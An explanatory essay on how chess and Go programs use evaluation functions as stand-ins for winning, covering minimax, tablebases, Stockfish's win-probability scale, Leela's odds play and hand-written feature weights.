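# Evaluation functions in chess and Go programs as stand-ins for winning

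## Why a program cannot compute whether a position is won

Chess and Go programs are built to win, but in almost every position that arises in play, no program can compute whether it is winning. Programs instead combine a search with an evaluation function. The search tries out moves and replies some way ahead. Where it stops, the evaluation function, which is a rule or a neural network, gives the position a number estimating how good it is for one side. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination to the earliest days of computer chess. Alan Turing proposed it in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it.

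The evaluation is a stand-in for winning. What sort of stand-in a program needs depends on what exactly is out of reach, and why.

### The value that every position has

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules bring every game to an end, so each position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This class is the position's true value, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper from which most later chess programming descends, took this theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He added that for practical purposes it shows only that a true value exists. Nobody knows a practical method for finding that value in general.

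A chess position includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling and en passant moves remain legal, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. That count matters because a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

In principle one finds the true value by working backward from the end of the game, a method that game theorists call backward induction. Write +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. Then:

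- if the game is over, the value is the result;
- if White is to move, the value is the highest among the positions White can move to;
- if Black is to move, the value is the lowest among the positions Black can move to.

This is the minimax rule. (Many books credit the method to Ernst Zermelo, who published on chess in 1913. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* rejects that and gives the credit to von Neumann and Morgenstern.)

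A ply is one move by one side, and a tree of two plies is enough to show how the rule works. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the game then ends.

| White's move | Results after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | −1, 0, −1 | −1 |

White should play B, and the position is a draw. Move A leads to more wins than any other move, but Black has no reason to allow them. A player who counted wins or averaged the results would choose A and lose.

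The table also shows why games are harder than many other search problems. Showing a short route through a set of cities proves that one exists. A proof that White wins must give a first move, then an answer to every possible reply, and so on until mate. Fraenkel (1996) observes in *Combinatorial Games* that solving a game therefore means finding an entire subtree of the possibilities rather than a single path.

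### Shannon's arithmetic

Shannon estimated what backward induction would cost. Averages from master games gave him about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black produce roughly 10^3 possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves by each side. That makes 10^120 continuations from the starting position, and Shannon thought the figure conservative, since masters usually resign well before mate. A machine that examined one continuation every microsecond would need, he wrote, more than 10^90 years for its first move. (His own figures give about 10^106 years, so "more than" is certainly right.)

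Later estimates are similar. The Chessprogramming wiki cites a 1994 estimate by Victor Allis of 10^123, which assumes 35 possible moves per turn and a game of 80 plies. Faster hardware doesn't help much either. In *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, Hsu (2025) estimates that a large modern installation is about 10^8 times as fast as the machine Shannon imagined, which is equivalent to reducing 10^120 to 10^112.

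Counting continuations overstates the work, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and a machine with enough memory would need to settle each position only once. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists every position with its correct move, and he put the number of entries at roughly 10^43. His formula is crude. Hsu points out that it counts arrangements of all 32 pieces, including impossible ones, and leaves out positions after a pawn has promoted. But nobody thinks there are few enough positions to store. Go has far more, about 2×10^170. John Tromp computed the exact number in 2016, and *Using Go in Teaching Theory of Computation* (Farr, 2019) reports that there is no equivalent exact count for chess.

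### Nim, and the limits of counting

A game can be big without being hard, so size alone doesn't explain why chess is hard. The standard example is Nim, in which two players face several piles of matches. Each in turn takes any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins.

The true value of a Nim position comes from a short calculation. Write the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move has lost against correct play; otherwise the player to move can win. Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

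| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle count is odd, so the player to move can win. The winning move is to take two matches from the pile of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5, which makes every count even. Any move the opponent then makes changes exactly one pile, so it changes at least one binary digit and makes at least one count odd. The first player can always make the counts even again, and since the empty table has even counts (all zero), the first player eventually clears it.

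A chess program with such a function would try each legal move, compute the true value of the resulting position, and play a move with the best value, without looking any further ahead.

Aviezri Fraenkel argued this point in a note in the mathematics magazine Plus. *Editorial* (2006) gives his example of a Nim game with 140 piles of up to 140 tokens. If the piles are treated as distinct, the game has 141^140 positions, or about 10^300, far more than any estimate for chess, yet a computer finds the winning move in seconds at most. Chess may also have a short rule that nobody has found yet.

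Fraenkel thought this very unlikely because of a theorem that he and David Lichtenstein had proved in 1981 about chess on an n by n board. In their version, as *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes it, each side has one king, the numbers of the other pieces grow with the board, and play may start from any arrangement. Deciding who wins is then EXPTIME-complete. This means that some algorithm solves the problem in time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, but no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the size. For comparison, 299^2 is 89,401, while 2^299 exceeds the estimated number of particles in the observable universe.

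The upper bound is easy, since brute-force search takes exponential time. For the lower bound, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from an artificial logic game already known to require exponential time. Two players take turns setting variables, and a player loses if a certain formula is true after his move. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the construction. Clusters of chess pieces represent the variables, and queens travel from them to other clusters that represent the clauses of the formulas. White can force a win on the board exactly when the first player can win the logic game, so a fast method for chess would also solve the logic game quickly, which is impossible. J. M. Robson proved the corresponding theorem for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984, according to the chronology in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*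 (2018).

The theorem has less bearing on the ordinary board than people often suppose, because it concerns how the work grows as n grows, and in real chess n is always eight. Fraenkel conceded that the ordinary game might still have an easy perfect strategy that depends on the number eight, though he found this improbable. The result also depends on the rules. Storer showed that generalised chess becomes PSPACE-complete if it has a draw rule like the fifty-move rule, with a limit that grows only polynomially with the board, as *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) recounts. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems also need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Hearn, who had spent a good deal of time trying to prove such theorems about Go, told a mailing list that he did not think they were really relevant to computer Go.

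He is right that knowing the theorems doesn't help anyone write a better program. But they do rule out a full chess counterpart of the Nim rule. The binary calculation works for any number of piles of any size, while no comparably quick calculation can work for generalised chess on every board. An exact shortcut for ordinary chess would have to rely on something specific to the 8×8 board, and nobody has reported such a shortcut in the seventy-six years since Shannon's paper.

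### What computers have settled

The theorems do not rule out solving a game at its ordinary size, and checkers is the clearest example. The generalised game is EXPTIME-complete, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta solved the ordinary 8×8 game and found it to be a draw. They combined a search from the opening with a database that, by Hsu's figure, held 3.9×10^13 endgame positions. For Awari, an African sowing game, researchers in 2002 stored all 889,063,398,406 positions.

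Othello may be the most recent game to be solved. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced a computation showing that perfect play ends in a draw. The game has about 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible game records. A program that follows this type of solution from the start of the game is guaranteed at least a draw, but the solution need not include the true value of every position that two weak players might reach.

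Nobody has solved chess from the opening, but people have solved endings with few enough pieces. A tablebase stores the true value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings. Its makers compute these values by backward induction. They mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move. Then they mark as won every position with a move to a lost one, and as lost every position whose moves all lead to won ones. They repeat the last two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions in tables with fewer pieces, so they have to build those tables first.

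The complete tables currently cover positions with up to seven pieces. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess server Lichess, revoof gave the count as 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions, compressed into 18.4 terabytes. Shannon's dictionary would hold about 10^28 times as many positions.

An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred, to 3.8×10^16. In February 2026 Lichess put part of the eight-piece tables online. Lichess' *Op1* explains that Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas made the computation manageable by including only positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, so they could work out these positions without first computing most of the other eight-piece endings. The tables cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that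 people reach in games.

A game of chess begins with 32 pieces, and Lichess says that even the full set of eight-piece tables is "not on the horizon". Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the seven-piece tables and posts as syzygy, estimated the set's size at 1.5 to 2 petabytes in a May 2026 forum thread, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, and did not expect it before the end of 2030. After a trial run he grew more hopeful about the computing time and decided that the main difficulty was finding someone to host the files.

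### Stopping early

Shannon proposed that the program look ahead a limited number of plies instead of searching to the end of the game. At each position where it stops, called a leaf, it applies an approximate evaluation function based on such things as the pieces each side has left (he offered a sample formula). It then treats these estimates as if they were game results and works backward from them with minimax.

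In Shannon's own illustration, White again has three moves and Black three replies to each, giving nine leaves. The lowest evaluation is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first move, and the position's backed-up value is +1. The procedure is the same as in the table of wins and losses above, except that the numbers at the leaves are now guesses rather than facts about the game.

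The true value of a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, while Shannon's evaluation function ranges more or less continuously from very bad to very good. Shannon thought it should. Between perfect players, the smallest winning advantage is worth as much as mate in one. He imagined two such "mental giants" sitting down and looking at the pieces, after which they would immediately agree to a draw or one would resign. Players who can make mistakes will win easily when a queen ahead but may find it very difficult to win when a pawn ahead.

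The true value cannot express this difference, because all winning moves have the same value. All drawing moves also share a value, which may be the more serious problem. If chess is a draw from the starting position, as master games suggest, then many reasonable opening moves presumably have the value 0, and a program that used only this value would have no basis for choosing between developing a knight and advancing a rook's pawn.

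Tablebases show that a program can know a position is won and still fail to win it. The Syzygy set has two parts. One records only win, draw or loss, and the other records a distance, the number of moves the winning side needs to reach mate or a winning capture or pawn move. revoof notes that an engine needs the distances to convert complicated endings reliably. The win/draw/loss tables ignore how far the fifty-move count has already run, so a program that only moves from one "won" position to another can fail to make progress until the opponent claims a draw. Some wins can be completed within the fifty-move limit only with few or no moves to spare. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports an eight-piece position whose win takes 584 moves, which is a win only if one ignores the fifty-move rule.

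A program that has the true value of every position can still benefit from finer distinctions when its opponent is fallible. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes such a program for a much smaller board game. The complete solution treats all draws as equal, so the draws were sorted into subclasses to let the program steer toward positions where opponents tend to make mistakes. In one family of positions, the opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

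The evaluation function therefore has to be a graded proxy for a goal that has only win, draw and loss. The rules of the game don't define "slightly better", so the extra grades have to come from somewhere else. This also makes an evaluation function hard to check, because outside the tablebases programmers have no true value to compare it with. They mostly let programs play each other and see which scores more.

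The usual scale for such results is Elo, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. The formula does not distinguish 76 wins and 24 losses from 52 wins and 48 draws. It depends only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, and no number on the scale marks perfect play.

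## Choosing what the evaluation should measure

Programmers need to decide what the finer differences between evaluation scores mean, but many never have. In his 1997 UC Irvine lecture notes, *Evaluation Functions*, David Eppstein wrote that the number might estimate the probability of winning, but that in most programs "it's just a number".

A program that uses minimax chooses moves only by comparing which evaluations are higher. If a programmer doubles or cubes every evaluation, their order doesn't change, so the program plays the same moves. According to slides from the University at Buffalo, chess programs can therefore rescale their evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order.

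Programs that average evaluations need more than a scale that ranks positions correctly, because the choice of scale can change which move has the better average. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual method in Go, works by averaging. Suppose one move leads to two positions worth 0 and +8 pawns, and another leads to two positions worth +3 each. Measured in pawns, the first move has the better average, 4 against 3. But if 0, +3 and +8 correspond to expected scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, the second move is better, 0.90 against 0.745.

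It also has to be clear what the evaluation's number estimates, because otherwise no one can check whether it is right.

### Material and the true value

The oldest measure is material, the total value of each side's pieces, counted in pawns. It is quick to compute and gives a program a definite goal in most positions. But a side can be ahead in material and still be unable to force a win, as when a king and two knights, about six pawns ahead of a lone king, cannot force mate.

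In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, Abramson and Korf (1987) objected to what they described as a popular view, that an evaluation function should estimate a position's true value. They argued that because nobody can compute that value, it can't be used to compare two evaluation functions or to train one.

Requiring two properties instead avoids part of this objection. The evaluation of a finished game should equal the result, and the evaluation should stay the same as long as both sides play their best moves. Only the true value has both properties in every position, because the evaluation must match the result reached by following the best moves to the end of the game. A programmer can test the second property without knowing any true values by evaluating a position, searching a few plies, and comparing the original evaluation with the backed-up value. If they differ a lot,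 at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since a function that gave every unfinished game a 0 would pass nearly all such tests.

Abramson and Korf also saw two drawbacks in the usual substitute, letting programs play each other. A match compares whole programs, so the result depends on the search as well as the evaluation, and which of two functions does better may change with search depth. A match also gives no absolute measure of how good either function is.

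### Random play

Abramson and Korf's own proposal was to evaluate a position by what would happen if both players chose their moves at random. Abramson (1990), in *Expected-outcome*, later called this the "proper evaluation" of a position. Write V(g) for the result of a finished game g, and P(g) for the probability that random play from the position ends in g. The expected outcome is

E = Σ P(g) · V(g),

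where the sum runs over every way the game could finish. P(g) is one divided by the product of the numbers of legal moves at each step on the way to g.

Weighting endings by their probability under random play can give a different value from counting them equally. Suppose a position has two legal moves. One wins immediately, and the other leads to a position with three replies, each of which ends the game as a loss. Random play wins half the time, so with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected outcome is 0. Counting the endings equally gives one win and three losses, an average of −½. An earlier report, *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (1987), referred to the probability that a randomly chosen ending is a win, which could mean either calculation.

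Basing an evaluation on random play seems strange, since it would favor the losing move A in the earlier table of wins and losses, where A has the highest expected outcome, +⅓. Abramson and Korf answered that programs normally apply an evaluation function only at the leaves, so minimax would already have accounted for a reply one ply away, and beyond the leaves the program has no information about which moves either player will choose. They also argued that a strong position should be easier for anyone to win, including a player who moves at random. They regarded the usefulness of random play for evaluation as an empirical question.

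In small games that a computer could search completely, Abramson and Korf counted how often each evaluation chose a move that was not optimal. Choosing moves by expected outcome led to about a sixth as many errors as a standard evaluation in tic-tac-toe, and about a third as many in Othello on small boards. For full-size Othello, they estimated the expected outcome by sampling random games. A player using these estimates without any lookahead beat a conventional function, which added up weights for the occupied squares, by 48 games to 2. But it often needed as much as an hour for a move, while its opponent never took more than two seconds, and Abramson and Korf called the opponent weak.

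Fitting the weights of a conventional function to the sampled values gave a faster evaluation, and the fitted weights played about as well as an expert's. Another function, fitted to the expected difference in discs at the end of the game rather than to the expected result, was rated 25 to 85 points above the others. That is a modest gain, as about 200 points separate one class of Othello player from the next. The likely reason is that a random game won by 40 discs gives more information about a position than one won by 2, while a record of wins and losses treats them alike.

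The expected margin of victory is a natural thing for an evaluation to measure in any game that ends with a count, such as Othello or Go. Chess has no such count, and a checkmate scores the same however much material the winner has left.

### The chance of winning against an equal player

Random players can be replaced by better ones. For any two players whose habits are known, the expected result V of a position satisfies

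V(position) = Σ p(m) · V(position after m),

where p(m) is the probability that the player to move chooses m. If p is equal for all legal moves, this is Abramson's expected outcome. If each player always chooses a best move, it is the true value. And if p describes how often the program itself would choose each move, V is the expected result of the program against an equal opponent.

This last version is easy to check, at least over many positions. A tester can collect positions that the program evaluated equally in its own games and count how many it went on to win. Eppstein had recommended something similar, and he also argued that probabilities combine more sensibly than scores in pawns. Suppose White has a 30% chance of winning soon by an attack and a 10% chance of losing soon to a counterattack. The other 60% of the time, the game reaches an endgame, which White wins half the time. White's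 overall chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. A sum of bonuses would count the endgame advantage in full, however unlikely the game was to reach an endgame. Eppstein admitted that nobody had tried his formula in a real program and that ordinary sums worked well enough.

Stockfish, a free chess engine that wins most computer tournaments, is the clearest example of a program with such a scale. Chess programs customarily give their evaluations in centipawns, which were originally hundredths of a pawn, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish lost this connection after 2020, when it adopted NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions without adding up piece values. According to a developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), the program won half its games against itself from positions it displayed as +1.13 in June 2020, and by July 2022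 that figure had risen to +1.67.

Since version 15.1, released a few weeks after that note, +1.00 has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The developers get the scale from a curve that they fit to the results of test games:

W(v) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b)).

Here v is the evaluation in the program's internal units, a is the evaluation at which the program wins half its games, and b controls how steeply the chance of winning rises around that point. The chance of losing is W(−v), and the rest is the chance of a draw. The program displays v divided by a. Both a and b depend on how much material remains, counting 1 for each pawn, 3 for each knight or bishop, 5 for each rook and 9 for each queen, for a total of 78 at the start of the game.

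The most recent fit, from 1 September 2026, appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). At a material count of 58, a is 304.2 and b is 60.6. These values give:

| Displayed evaluation | Internal v | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 152 | 7.5% | 92.4% | under 0.1% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 304 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 0.75 |
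| +1.50 | 456 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.01% | 0.96 |

An advantage of half a "pawn" nearly always leads to a draw, and one of a pawn and a half nearly always leads to a win. Games between equal engines from balanced openings almost all end in draws, so the developers fitted the curve to games from openings that favour one side.

### Why the scale moved in 2026

The September fit lowered the parameter a from 385 to 304, a much larger change than the January fit, which raised it from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). The September fit used about 109 million positions from two million games, all played by versions of Stockfish dating from 19 August or later. Those versions won half their games from positions they displayed as about +0.78, so the developers had to stretch the scale to bring that figure back to +1.00.

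The note with the change gives no reason why the evaluations had shrunk. The most likely cause is a new network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the developers adopted one, trained by a different method, on the afternoon of 19 August, within half an hour of the first version in the data. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) records an earlier case, in which the developers raised the constant from 328 to 345 because a changed set of networks had made the internal evaluations drift upward.

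The August network's better play is unlikely to have lowered the constant by a fifth. Better play could also lower the constant, since a program that converts its advantages more reliably needs a smaller advantage to win half its games. But the August network was only very slightly stronger than the old one in long test games, and it failed one of the tests at short time limits.

The refit did not change any of Stockfish's moves. Stockfish compares internal values of v when it searches, and applies the curve and the division by a only when it reports the result to the user. The evaluation shown for the same position would have been +0.78 before 1 September and +1.00 after, with the same recommended move.

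The old meaning of a centipawn is still in use after the change in scale. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains +100 centipawns as being about a pawn better, although its reference engine, Stockfish 16.1, uses the new scale.

The new meaning has its own limitation, because it holds only for the players who produced the data. Stockfish's documentation warns that the chance of winning depends on the opponent and on the time limit. Lichess uses a much flatter curve, based on games between people rated around 2300. A forum thread there, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the formula, which amounts to

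expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

At +1.00 the Lichess formula gives an expected score of 0.59, while Stockfish would score 0.75 against itself. At +1.50 the figures are 0.63 and 0.96. Some of the gap may come from older units in the Lichess formula, but much of it is surely real, because people at that level lose many games that Stockfish would win.

### Indifference among winning moves

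A program that maximizes only its chance of winning scores winning moves almost equally. On Stockfish's curve, an evaluation of +3.00 means a win in more than 99.99% of games, so a move that reaches +6.00 improves on one that keeps +3.00 by less than 0.01 percentage points. Any noise in the program's estimates would make it choose between the two more or less at random. Stockfish mostly avoids this problem because its internal v keeps rising after the winning chance levels off.

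Go players clearly saw the effect of choosing moves by winning chance once programs such as AlphaGo became stronger than people. In endgames they were already winning, these programs often played slack moves, which gave up points for no apparent reason. Suppose one move leaves a lead of 20 points and an estimated winning chance of 99.5%, and another leaves a lead of 2 points and an estimated chance of 99.6%. A program that compares only winning chances plays the second move and gives up 18 points.

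If the estimates are right, the slack move does no harm, since the margin of victory doesn't matter in Go. But if the program has misjudged a group of stones, it might still win with a lead of 20 points and not with a lead of 2. In principle the estimated chance of winning already allows for such mistakes, but a program's estimates can't be relied on to a tenth of a percentage point. Slack moves are also a nuisance to people who use the program to study the endgame.

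Maximizing the margin alone would have the opposite fault. A program 10 points ahead would start a risky fight for another 20 if the average came out higher, and it would sometimes lose a game that it only had to finish. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, therefore keeps the result as its main aim and adds a smaller term for the score. A simple evaluation of this kind is

U = (chance of winning − chance of losing) + c · f(expected margin),

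where f rises with the margin but levels off at −1 and +1. The second term can then never differ by more than 2c between two moves. With c = 0.05, the program gives up at most 5 percentage points of winning chance for the sake of the score, and usually far less. Where the chances are equal, it takes the points.

Chess games aren't scored in points, but a program can count moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a large neural network and searches by Monte Carlo tree search, tended to "shuffle", moving pieces back and forth in a won position without getting closer to mate. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) describes a solution, an added network output called the moves-left head that predicts how much longer the game will last. The search can then take the shorter of two routes to a win. The developers also hoped that using the prediction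 while Leela generated its training games would make later networks shuffle less even without it.

Stockfish does something similar when its search reaches a tablebase. It reports a won tablebase position as 200.00 pawns and subtracts 0.01 for every ply needed to get there, so 199.50 means a forced route of 50 plies. The subtraction makes the program prefer the shortest route. A neural network that played chess without search had no such preference and failed to finish some games it was winning.

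### Playing a particular opponent

Losing moves also all have the same true value, and the choice among them depends most on the opponent. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the chess engine Komodo, discussed an example in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Black could give up a rook, or could move the king and allow a forced mate that began with a sacrifice. An ordinary evaluation scores losing the rook higher, since being a rook down is not as bad as being mated. Kaufman preferred the king move, arguing that almost any strong player wins with an extra rook, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate. When two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result, which can depend on the opponent.

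Programmers have long used a crude setting called contempt to allow for the opponent's strength. It makes a program value a draw below zero against an opponent presumed weaker. Suppose a safe move leads to a win 10% of the time, a draw 88% and a loss 2%, and a risky move leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 45% and a loss 25%. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the safe move averages 0.08 and the risky move 0.05, so the program plays the safe move. If contempt lowers the value of a draw to −0.1, the averages become −0.008 and 0.005, and the program plays the risky move.

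| | Safe move | Risky move |
|---|---|---|
| Draw counts as 0 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Draw counts as −0.2 | −0.096 | −0.04 |

Contempt, a setting that lowers the value a program gives to a draw, can make it choose a risky move where it would otherwise play safe. To compare the moves this way, the program needs separate probabilities of winning, drawing and losing, because a single expected score doesn't show how likely a draw is.

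Lowering the value of a draw doesn't make the network's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss more accurate. Against a weaker opponent, some games that would be drawn or lost between equals become wins. Leela has a more elaborate setting, WDL contempt, which adjusts those chances for a difference in strength.

It worked very well in odds games, in which Leela starts without one of its pieces. An evaluation based on games between equals is nearly useless there. Taken literally, Stockfish's curve implies that a side at −3.00 wins about two games in a billion, so almost every move looks equally hopeless. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves matters much less in these games than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse to get chances to win, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns. Volunteers have also trained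 separate networks for some handicaps.

The results against people are remarkable. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world:

| Leela started without | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9½–4½ |
| A queen | Bullet | Drawn |

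Nakamura had expected the rook to make more of a difference. The drawn match is weaker evidence about the queen than it seems, because bullet is faster than blitz and gives a person even less time to avoid mistakes.

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that at the December 2025 tournament, nobody playing with an extra rook won a game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some lost with 90 to 92%. These figures probably overstate how well one has to play to win. Lichess calculates accuracy from a player's estimated winning chances, which change less for the same change in evaluation when one side is far ahead. A drop from +5.00 to +4.00 lowers them by about 5 percentage points, while a drop from +0.50 to −0.50 lowers them by 9. A player with an extra rook can therefore make fairly large mistakes and keep a high accuracy score.

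The handicaps have kept growing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player rated above 2500 in blitz to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight.

Slower games have been harder for Leela. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a match at classical time limits with an extra knight, though the forum report *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* calls the match close. His win is consistent with the method depending on mistakes, since people make fewer of them when they have more time. The extra sacrifices would gain nothing against a perfect opponent. There is good reason to keep the ordinary evaluation in a program that will play equally strong opponents, or that people use to find the objectively best move.

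## Writing an evaluation by hand

For about seventy years, nearly all strong chess programs used evaluation functions that people had written. Most followed the pattern of the sample formula in Shannon's 1950 paper. It takes things that chess players already look for, gives each one a weight, and adds them up:

f = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M + …

Each letter stands for White's count of something minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (sharing a file), backward (behind their neighbours and unable to advance safely) and isolated (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side would have if it were that side's turn.

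The king's weight of 200 accounts for checkmate, and any number larger than all the other terms combined would work. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. The dots stand for many other terms he thought a program should have.

### Two positions

Chess players name a square by its file, lettered a to h from White's left, and its rank, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a6, f7, g7 and h7.

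| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 17 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +1.8 |

The isolated pawn is on a6. The formula puts White almost two pawns ahead, which is about what a chess player would say.

Now suppose White has a king on f4, a bishop on e4 and a pawn on h5, and Black has only a king on h8. White has 21 legal moves and Black has 2, so the formula gives 3 + 1 − 0.5 + 1.9 = +5.4. But the position is a draw. The pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square, and White's bishop can only reach light squares. Black keeps the king in or next to the corner, and White cannot drive it out.

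If the bishop stands on e3 instead, it moves on dark squares and White wins. The bishop has fewer moves from there, so the formula gives this position only +4.8, which is lower than its score for the draw.

An obvious repair is to add a bonus for the colour of the bishop's squares and another for the pawn's file. It doesn't work. A pawn on the a-file promotes on a8, a light square, so with Black's king already in the right corner the results are:

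| | Pawn on the a-file | Pawn on the h-file |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop on light squares | Win | Draw |
| Bishop on dark squares | Draw | Win |

The two winning cases together contain each of the four bonuses once, and so do the two drawn cases. The two totals are therefore equal whatever the weights are, so at least one of the draws must score as high as one of the wins. Whether the position is won or drawn depends on the combination of bishop and pawn, and a program that only adds up separate features needs an extra feature for that combination.

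Shannon wrote the formula for the middle of the game and said he would not consider the endgame at all, so this example is not a fair criticism of him. He also expected such failures, since he thought his principles had only "a kind of statistical validity" and could probably each be contradicted by particular positions. He warned too that the formula makes no sense in the middle of an exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead.

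### Features, phases and weights

Later programmers mostly extended Shannon's list. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* names king safety, control of the centre, trapped pieces and space among the usual features. It also lists piece-square tables, which give each kind of piece a bonus or penalty depending on the square it stands on. A knight might get +20 centipawns in the centre and −40 in a corner.

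The more features a program has, the more they overlap. The programmer Ed Schröder gave an example in Tom Likens's 2014 forum thread *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*. When White's pawn moves from a2 to a4, the rook behind it gains two squares, so the mobility term rises. If the piece-square table also rewards advanced pawns, the evaluation rewards a rather pointless move twice. Schröder's own program scored this move too highly for that reason, so he raised the table's values for pawns on a2 and a3 in the opening. The new values made sense only as a correction to the mobility term.

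Game phase adds another complication. A king in the centre is in danger while the queens are on the board and useful after they have gone. Shannon suggested separate programs for the opening, middle game and endgame, but a sudden switch between evaluations causes trouble. If an exchange of rooks takes the game across the boundary and the score jumps by half a pawn, the program will seek or avoid that exchange merely because of the jump. The usual solution is a tapered evaluation, which gives each feature two weights and blends them:

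value = p · (middlegame weight) + (1 − p) · (endgame weight).

Here p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. If a central king is worth −60 centipawns in the middlegame and +40 in the endgame, it is worth +15 when p is 0.25.

The programmer then has to choose the weights, either by taking them from chess books or by guessing them and testing the guesses in matches. Matches measure winning, which is the programmer's actual goal, but they are slow. It may take tens of thousands of games to detect the effect of a small change in one weight, and a program can have hundreds of weights.

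### Samuel's checkers program

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that adjusted its own weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes its evaluation as a sum of weighted terms, much like Shannon's. Samuel thought of the terms as a series of intermediate goals. If the program could look far enough ahead, it would only need to check whether it was still in the game. Since it can't, it looks for a gain in pieces or, failing that, a positional advantage that tends to lead to one later.

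According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. After each move it scored the current position twice, once with a very short search that only settled pending captures and once with its full search. It then adjusted its weights to bring the quick score closer to the full-search score, which is usually better because the full search looks further ahead. For example, if the full-search score is higher than the quick score in positions where the program controls the centre, the weight for the centre should go up.

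This is the consistency test from Abramson and Korf's paper, used here for learning, and all-zero weights would pass it. Samuel prevented this by excluding the piece advantage term from the learning. In that term, a king counted one and a half times as much as an ordinary piece. He regarded the term's sign as part of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program could only get better at "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces.

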